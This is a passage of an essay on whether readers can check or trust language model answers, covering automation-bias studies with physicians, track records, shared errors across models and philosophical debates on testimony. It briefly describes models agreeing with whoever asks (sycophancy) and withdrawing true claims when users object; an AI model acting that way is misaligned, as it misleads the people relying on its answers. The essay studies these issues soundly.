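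Readers with enough expertise to check an answer seem not to need it. If that were so, step 2 would be false only for readers who had no use for the answer.

Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Most people would need a long time with pen and paper to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. They could confirm in under a minute that 83 × 97 works.

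Something similar seems to happen with doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer of a system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64 percent of the time when CORA was right, but those who had been right gave up the right answer 35 percent of the time when CORA was wrong.

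So these physicians often accepted a right answer that they had failed to find. Some may have been less sure of themselves when they were wrong, and more willing to follow any advice. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

An expert can save time even on questions she could answer herself. Suppose a translator needs 60 minutes to translate a letter and 15 to check a model's version, and starts afresh if she finds it wrong. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, she spends 15 minutes checking every letter and 60 minutes redoing one in five, an average of 27 minutes. If her check catches every mistake, asking the model saves time whenever:

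probability that the answer is right > time to check ÷ time to do the work

For her, that threshold is 25 percent. If checking took 55 minutes, the threshold would be 92 percent, and using the same model would add 7 minutes per letter.

Her client, who knows only a little German, can compare the names, dates and sums of money in the translation with the original, and make sure that no *nicht* ("not") is missing. He will overlook a clumsy phrase or a misread idiom, but he may not need to catch such errors if he mainly cares about the price and the delivery date.

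The dilemma is more serious when checking an answer means redoing the work. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems whose solutions were "simple to verify but difficult to guess". These solutions were simple to verify because somebody had already worked them out. Solving the four-dimensional problem took one of the physicists behind the earlier paper about a day, and the team estimates that other experts would once have needed several days. A researcher who got the same number from a model but had no solution to compare it with might have to do much of the calculation herself. She could first check whether the model's method reproduces the published result in five dimensions, which would catch some mistakes but not one made in adapting the method to four.

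People may be least careful with the answers that are hardest to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

Some evidence also suggests that the people a model helps most are not the ones best able to check its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased output from the model greatly reduced this improvement, so the physicians it helped were also exposed to its mistakes.

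### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experience helps doctors resist wrong advice, but it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

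| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A real product might not begin with ten correct suggestions in a row, so radiologists might trust it less.

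Doctors seemed much harder to mislead than laypeople in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program gave its verdict, and for some participants a language model explained it. The verdict alone raised accuracy by 9 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. With an explanation, the changes were 13 and 21 points. Another 153 participants, all primary care physicians, had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, but wrong verdicts barely affected their accuracy.

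But without help, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had few right answers to abandon. Comparing them with 320 medical students who did the same task is fairer. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the program was right. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the program against their training, whereas a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

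If so, clinicians who haven't yet formed a diagnosis should be less protected, and they were. Among physicians who got the language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the program was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

Training in how models fail doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5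 percent of cases in the group without planted errors and 76.1 percent in the group with them. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, their accuracy on the other three differed by about 29 points.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the 72 physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figures and the ratings, the trial can't show which helped.

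Doctors can also read a source with more understanding than a layperson, but Chanda and colleagues found that sources can mislead them too. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Groups of three physicians judged, by majority vote, whether any passage that CORA cited supported its answer. CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where they found support and 66 percent of those where they found none. The published percentages imply that the physicians found support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers on these questions, so reading the citations failed to catch 46 percent of the errors.

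Such passages seem to have persuaded physicians. In cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the passages convincing because the answer had already convinced them.

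An explanation can give an expert something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those who had no model, while those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did little better than those who had no model. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps. On cases where its answers were equally good or bad in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

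The results are better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of responses from a model called AMIE. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually caught the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall.

Expertise doesn't help researchers who cite a paper without reading it. In 2024 researchers in Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two preprints, which thanked a colleague at Starfleet Academy and stated that "this entire paper is made up". Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* recounts that other researchers still cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted. Sharp warns that anyone who copies a reference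 from another paper without opening the cited work risks the same embarrassment.

### When the model is right more often than the expert

Experts who check an answer against their own knowledge can misjudge it because that knowledge is wrong. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers as wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, the agent's answers turned out to be right.

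When an expert and an agent disagree, which of them is more likely to be right therefore depends on how good the model is. Suppose an expert's own solutions are right 95 percent of the time, and that she and the agent make mistakes independently. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, it will be right and she will be wrong on 4.9 percent of problems, while the reverse is true on 1.9 percent. So if exactly one of them is right, it is the agent 72 percent of the time. An agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems with the same access to the web. If exactly one of her and that agent were right, it would be the agent only 6 percent of the time.

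The expert's check is still useful. The physicists in the test had answered wrongly, but they recognised their mistakes when a conflicting answer made them look again. With a model this accurate, an expert should treat a disagreement as a reason to recheck both answers. If she just prefers her own, she will do worse than if she always accepted the model's.

Experts seem to override good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that where AI alone did better than humans, having a human double-check it made the results significantly worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians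 with access to a model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

These comparisons use cases with a known right answer, but on some hard cases doctors often miss it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment for complex cases of sepsis only 47 percent of the time. In such cases, a doctor's own first choice is a poor check on a model's advice.

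Collins and Thorne expect human experts to keep an advantage on new kinds of questions. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestants had survived an apocalypse. In the standard problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, hoping for a car rather than a goat. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. All 20 models advised switching, while all ten people whose answers the researchers counted raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

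AI models can now solve some problems that have no precedent in writing. This contradicts Collins and Thorne, who conclude that models fail on such problems and only seem to get cleverer because people write down the solutions. Chandra and colleagues' problems had no published answers, although most of them called for known techniques. AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which had a million-dollar prize. Chandra and colleagues still see a role for experts in choosing which questions to ask, because in their experience, which they haven't measured, agents propose problems with too much uninteresting detail.

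*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) argues that AI will make experts more valuable. A model can produce an answer without giving anyone the understanding that people used to gain by working it out. Somebody very skilled must then check the answer carefully, because its errors don't stand out at a glance. Schliesser expects checking to become harder and more expensive as models solve the easier problems.

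Rising demand for checking makes experts more valuable only if they remain good at it and no machine does it more cheaply. A program can already check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof. Schliesser replies that people would have to maintain and repair the checking machines, and would find them hard to understand too. That is a reason to expect some demand for experts, but their expertise might be in the machines rather than in medicine or physics.

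### Does relying on models erode the skill to check them?

If experts stop doing the work themselves, they may lose some of the knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

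*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), however, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally, though it compared only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether such systems improve or erode doctors' skills over time. These systems also highlight parts of an image rather than write answers, and a doctor could get worse at finding growths unaided without getting worse at judging whether a highlighted spot is one.

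A greater risk may be that beginners never acquire the skill. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. In physics, Chandra and colleagues point out that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers. Supervisors can still assign them as exercises, but a student who hands a problem to an agent misses the practice of solving it.

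One way to keep practising is to commit to an answer before looking at the model's. In the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, participants who did this ended up about as accurate as those who saw the program's suggestion first.

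## Trusting the source instead of checking the answer

Patients usually judge a doctor by qualifications, a friend's experience, or whether the last treatment worked, rather than by working out the diagnosis themselves. A reader who can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones could judge the model similarly. According to step 4 of the argument, reading an answer leaves its probability of being right at the base rate, but the argument doesn't rule out her learning what the base rate is.

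### What a novice can go by

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

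He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is less useful for judging a language model.

A novice who can't follow a debate may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness gives those too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly on every subject, and it can find something to say against almost any objection. The reader will learn more from the parts of an argument she can test herself, such as the population figures that contradicted the conclusion of the explanation about Brazil.

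A model's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on an exam or a standard test. When a person passes a medical exam, an employer can assume many abilities that the exam didn't test, because people who have the tested abilities usually have the others too. For example, anyone who can write a competent essay on chemistry can count the letters in a short word, but DeepSeek-V3 could write the essay and still miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. A model's score is therefore good evidence about questions like the ones in the test, and weaker evidence about others.

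As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A model isn't paid for its answers, but its developer has products to sell and users to please. Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A reader who asks "Is it eczema?" may therefore get weaker evidence than one who describes the rash and asks what it is.

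### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice would seem to need expertise herself to judge whether the expert's past answers were right. He replies that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it is running again. An expert's successes in such cases are rarely lucky guesses, because there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones.

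Suppose a reader picks 30 of a model's answers at random, checks them all and finds no mistakes. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time would get through 30 checks without a mistake only about 4 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). She can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 10 percent. For any run without mistakes, the limit is roughly:

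highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of answers checked

She would need about 300 checks without a mistake to bring the limit down to 1 percent. A single mistake among the first 30 would raise it from 10 percent to 15. The true error rate may be well below the limit, but 30 clean checks can't show that, because a model that is wrong once in 20 answers would pass them all about a fifth of the time.

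The woman with the customer record needed a line of code to have more than a 90 percent chance of being right before she ran it unchecked. If she had checked 30 answers to similar requests and found no errors, that would just about justify running it. If her alternative were the reliable manual, the threshold would rise to 98 percent, and she would need about 150 checks without an error.

She could also use published tests. These often contain thousands of questions, so they can measure an error rate much more precisely than she can. But the questions may be unlike hers, and a developer may replace a model without changing its name, in which case the old results are for a model she no longer uses.

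### When a good record doesn't carry over

These figures hold only if she picks the 30 answers at random from all those she plans to rely on. Often she can't, because she has no way to check some of them.

Suppose a user asks a model 200 questions and can check its answers to 150 of them. The model gets 99 percent of those 150 right but only 70 percent of the other 50. If she checks 30 of the 150, there is a 74 percent chance that she finds no mistakes. If she then trusts the model on the 50 answers she can't check, about 15 of them will be wrong.

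A model is likely to be more accurate on questions that a user can easily check than on other questions. A fact that is easy to look up probably appears many times in the model's training text, and models learn such facts best, as Kalai and colleagues found with capital cities. Developers can also train a model on problems that a program can mark automatically, such as sums, which improves it most where checking is easy. To measure the error rate on the other questions, she could pay a specialist to check a random sample of them. Or, as in Goldman's eclipse example, she could ask about things she will be able to see for herself in a month.

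The novelist Michael Crichton described how people mistakenly forget what they have learned about a source's reliability. A physicist reads a newspaper article about physics and finds it full of errors, then turns the page and believes what the same newspaper says about foreign affairs. Crichton called this *Gell-Mann amnesia*, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

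Some people now deliberately judge a source on subjects they don't know by how well it handles one they do, a test called a *Gell-Mann check*. This works only to the extent that the source treats all subjects alike. A newspaper claims to apply the same standards to every article, so its errors about nuclear power are evidence against its political coverage. A philosophy teacher's confusion about nuclear power is weaker evidence against what they say about Kant, but it still counts, because someone who doesn't notice being confused about one subject may not notice it about another.

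A language model may be more like the teacher in its reliability, though it looks more like the newspaper because one program answers every question in the same manner. Its accuracy on a subject depends on how much people have written about it and how regular the facts are, so a mistake in counting letters is weak evidence of how well it answers medical questions.

Specialists can still learn something from testing a model in their own fields. They tend to ask hard questions there, and hard questions in different fields may have more in common than hard and easy questions in the same one. If a tax lawyer finds that a model invents cases about obscure tax rules, she has some reason to distrust it on obscure points of employment law, even if it gets the basics of employment law right whenever she checks.

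### When two sources agree

A reader who can't check an answer can ask a second source. Suppose she has no view on a yes/no question and asks two models that each get 80 percent of such questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 94 percent chance of being right (64 out of 68). If they make all the same mistakes, the chance is still 80 percent, and the second answer adds no information.

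Agreement can be even more valuable when there are many possible answers, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. After one model named Leo Baekeland as the inventor of plastic, the probability that this was correct was 20 percent. It would rise to 83 percent if a second model of the same quality, with independent mistakes, also named him.

Goldman used Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion helps. The first expert's opinion multiplies the odds that a claim is true by its likelihood ratio. The second expert's agreement multiplies them again, by the probability that she agrees when the first is right divided by the probability that she agrees when the first is wrong. For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 100 percent, so the second ratio is 1. A follower who repeats only 40 percent of the guru's opinions also adds nothing if he is as likely to repeat the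 false ones as the true ones. The second expert's agreement supports the claim only if she is less likely to agree with the first expert when he is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent, and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One kind of case seems awkward for the principle. If people chose to follow a guru because his earlier predictions came true, the number of followers he has is evidence that he is worth believing, even though they now repeat whatever he says. Goldman could answer that these followers did discriminate when they chose him.

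Language models learn from much of the same text, so if a misconception is common on the web, several models may pick it up without copying one another or following a single authority.

### How often models share their mistakes

Researchers measure shared mistakes with a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. If both models have the same error rate, the chance that both are wrong is:

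error rate² + correlation × error rate × (1 − error rate)

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The table applies these figures to two models that each get 80 percent of yes/no questions right. The last column gives the share of the first model's errors that the second model misses when used as a check.

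| Correlation of errors | Chance that an agreed answer is right | First model's mistakes that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 20% |
| 0.38 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.46 | 86% | 57% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |

With correlations like these, a second model catches about half of the first one's mistakes. That is useful for a check that takes a minute. But if the woman with the customer record asked two such models whether her line of code was right and both said yes, she would still fall short of her 90 percent. She would learn more if they disagreed, because she would know that one of them was wrong and that the question needed a better check.

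Polling more models helps less than one might expect. Chen also gave mathematics problems to 67 models, from leading ones down to small free ones. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, although the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3 percent. Some problems are evidently too hard for every model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. The vote counted weaker models equally with the best one, which probably lowered its score, but the models that got a question wrong also picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

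This is partly because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be the same across models.

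Models can even agree about things that don't exist. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models, all now old, write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one of the four options as correct. Models answering these questions picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The rate rose to 86 percent when the model writing the question had first composed a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph. The researchers tried a sample themselves and scored 35 and 55 percent, so the wording gave some clues, such as a marked option that was longer than the rest. The models still picked the marked option far more often than the researchers did, but because the concepts were invented, their agreement could not be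 evidence of a fact.

Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 percent to 8.9, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. How often two models are both wrong depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation. For example, two models that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, are both wrong on 9.8 percent of questions. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2 percent, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing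 each model's error rate to 10 percent lowers it to 4.2. A reader who has to choose a second model is therefore usually better off with the most accurate one she can get.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that requires no knowledge of the subject. A person asks a model whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, she can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which number is bigger. The test misses a model that gets both questions wrong, because its answers are consistent.

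A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so asking it again may not expose an error, although doing so caught many wrong answers in the test by Kalai and colleagues. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed hard science questions that students had put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifty times each. On 77 percent of the questions, at least 40 of the 50 replies chose the same option. Those answers were right 52 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 48 percent for all questions. A smaller model that reasoned step by step did better, with 72 percent of its consistent answers right compared with 58 percent of all its answers. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, and answers are more likely to match by chance when there are four options than when the answer is a date.

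### Reliable but unsafe

Suppose the reader does all this and establishes that a model gets 99 percent of her questions right. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that she still shouldn't trust it. His reasoning, in steps, is:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
2. Knowledge requires a safe belief, one that a person forms in a way that could not easily have produced a false one.
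3. Generative AI is reliable, but its answers could easily have been false.
4. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and nobody gains knowledge just by trusting it.

For the first premise, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw, so it nearly fails on every jump. He says it is reliable, but nobody should trust it. For the second, he describes someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost. Her belief is true, and was almost certain to be, but she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. If she had read the result in a respected newspaper, she would know.

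Pritchard also argues against trusting a model as one trusts a person, because a trustworthy informant must believe what she says and models, in his view, believe nothing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. People could still trust a model as they trust a thermometer, so the case against relying on its answers rests on safety.

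The parachute example is a doubtful test of the first premise, because a 1 percent chance of death is too high for almost any jumper, whatever the cause. Suppose a jumper can choose between two other parachutes. One draws a number on each jump and stays shut if a particular number in ten million comes up. The other fails only through a rare combination of faults that is nowhere near happening on an ordinary jump, but that combination kills one jumper in 100,000. The first is like the lottery, so it seems to be unsafe in Pritchard's sense, yet anyone who wants to live should choose it. Pritchard points out that jumpers carry a spare parachute so that failure could not easily happen. But a spare also makes failure less probable. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently, both fail once in 10,000. Probabilities and stakes seem to be enough for deciding whether to act on an answer.

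The second premise is more plausible. If newspapers misprint lottery results more than once in ten million, someone who goes by the odds is more likely to be right than someone who reads the paper, yet it still sounds odd to say that the person going by the odds knows her ticket lost. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds. Decision theory can explain that reaction without appealing to knowledge, since keeping the ticket is free and it might win. But it doesn't explain why people deny that someone going by the odds knows the ticket lost.

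### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

Pritchard supports his third premise by noting that models invent facts and sources. He also cites systems that describe pictures, where a change too slight for the eye to notice can turn a correct description into a wildly wrong one. The way chatbots write gives the premise further support, because they usually choose each word partly at random, according to probabilities they have computed. A wrong answer that had a 1 percent chance of coming up was about as close a possibility as a different number in a lottery draw.

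How close depends on the question, though. A current model asked a hundred times how to copy a Python list, in different wordings each time, would probably suggest a working line every time. If it were asked the same way for an obscure person's birthday, it might give dozens of different dates. Believing whatever a model says is therefore an unsafe way to form beliefs, but believing it only about beginner's Python may be safe. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing how broadly to describe a way of forming beliefs the *generality problem*. Pritchard's conclusion about generative AI as a whole depends on the broad description.

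"Somebody told me" is hardly a safer basis for a belief than "a model told me", because both describe the source too broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in which Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker. One day, for the first time, Fred makes up a story, telling her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. By chance, Barney has. Wilma has done nothing wrong and her belief is true, but she doesn't seem to know it. She would have known it if Fred had said the same thing because he knew it.

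The two situations look exactly alike to Wilma. Whether she gains knowledge depends on how Fred came to say what he said, which she can't see. The same may be true of a model's answers. A reader who believes `b = a.copy()` may be relying on thousands of programmers who tried it, but if she believes a correct birthday, she may be relying on a lucky guess. So she might know the first and not the second, even if nothing on the screen distinguishes them.

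Pritchard thinks human mistakes are different in kind from a model's. A person who gets something wrong was usually trying to get it right, and even a liar has a view about what is true. He argues that a model's inventions show "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon.

### Does indifference to the truth matter?

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, made a similar charge in the article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they took the term from Harry Frankfurt. They objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. They distinguished hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about his aims, from soft bullshit, in which he has no concern for the truth. They argued that ChatGPT produces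 at least the soft kind.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that even this is wrong. Much of the text that models learn to predict comes from people who are trying to say true things, or to persuade others of what they believe. To predict such text well, a model has to track what is true and what the writer believes, just as it has to track whether the text is in English or French. A model that mixed true and false statements at random would predict badly, and training would correct it.

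Gwern's argument works better for copying lists than for birthdays, where a model may have nothing to keep track of. It also shows only that a good predictor must represent the truth, not that it will state it. To predict a forum where people repeat a misconception, a model has to write the misconception. The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is consistent with this. When they read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the share of false statements that two models both accepted fell from 13.3 percent to 9.1 percent, because the internal verdicts were more accurate. The models evidently held some information about the truth that their answers left out. An ordinary reader couldn't use this method, though, because the researchers had to train it on statements already labelled true or false.

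Even if the charge of indifference is fair, it matters less to a reader than it seems to, because a source can be indifferent to the truth and still give answers that depend on it. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, but its readings still vary with it. A fraud who wants only to impress people might copy every answer from a good encyclopedia and nearly always be right. Indifference therefore doesn't establish Step 5, which requires a model's answers to be statistically *independent* of the truth. It also doesn't show that an answer could easily have been wrong, because that depends on what produced the answer. Pritchard himself likens generative AI to a thermometer when he denies that it has beliefs.

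He infers that models are indifferent to truth partly because they usually withdraw a false claim as soon as a user objects. A reader could use this to spot false claims if models withdrew them more readily than true ones. But if a model withdraws any claim she objects to, the withdrawal is no evidence that the claim was false.

### Do current models fit the description?

Pritchard limits his conclusion to generative AI and allows that later systems might be trustworthy, though he doubts that agents built on the same models will be. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes systems more precisely, by whether they can check their output against the facts. A model that has only its training text inherits the corrections people made when they tested claims and revised what they wrote, but it can't detect a new mistake of its own. A model that can also run code,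 search records or read an instrument can use the results to correct its mistakes. For example, it can write a function, run it, read the error message and revise the code. The model itself may be no better than before, but the whole system is less prone to error.

Many chatbots now search the web or run code before they answer, so Pritchard's description fits them less well than it fitted the ChatGPT of 2022. But Reynolds expects each addition to help only with tasks that need it. For example, searching the web couldn't help GPT-5.6 Sol with the question about *Doctor Fry*, because the biography apparently wasn't online. Pritchard's description still seems right for questions like that one.

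He also concedes that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they combine it with independent support, for instance by looking out for invented claims and checking them. By his own standard, a check does for an answer what the spare parachute does for a jumper. And since he grants that models' answers are very probably true, nothing he says supports step 5. He concludes only that believing an unchecked answer is not knowledge.

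### Testimony from something that isn't a person

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from one another's word, disagree about whether trust needs a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *reductionists*, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these can't all come from other people's word. *Non-reductionists*, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. They argue that if positive reasons were required, a tourist couldn't believe a stranger's directions, and small children couldn't learn from their parents.

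The choice between reductionism and non-reductionism matters less for language models than for strangers. Anyone who has heard that models invent facts already has a reason to doubt them, so even a non-reductionist would want a reason to trust them. The record of 30 checks that found no errors is the kind of positive reason reductionists ask for.

*Reliabilists* judge a belief by how dependable the process behind it is, whether or not the believer can say why. A reliabilist could therefore accept that a person gains justified beliefs from an accurate model, while Pritchard would also require safety. The encyclopedia describes a problem for some versions of this view. A driver hears from Rebecca that traffic is bad on one road and from Umar that another road is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the driver has no idea which is which. It seems strange to say that the driver is justified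 in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Someone who picks one of two chatbots without knowing anything about either is in the same position. She may have picked a good source, but she can't use its accuracy to decide how much to rely on its answers until she has some evidence of it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models can reliably pass on information for which people have already worked out the reasons, but worries that people will stop trying to understand those reasons themselves. When people can't assess the reasons, Hila asks them to keep evaluating how reliable their sources are, as a reader who uses a source's track record does.

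Ideally, users would trust a chatbot exactly as much as it deserves, but this is hard to do. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, compares beliefs formed from a chatbot's answers to beliefs formed by reading an instrument. Users can't see what data the chatbot learned from or how it arrives at an answer, and its fluent conversation encourages them to treat it as a person. In March 2023, one of these philosophers asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1802, nearly three centuries after his death. People would usually notice if a thermometer were wrong by a similar margin.

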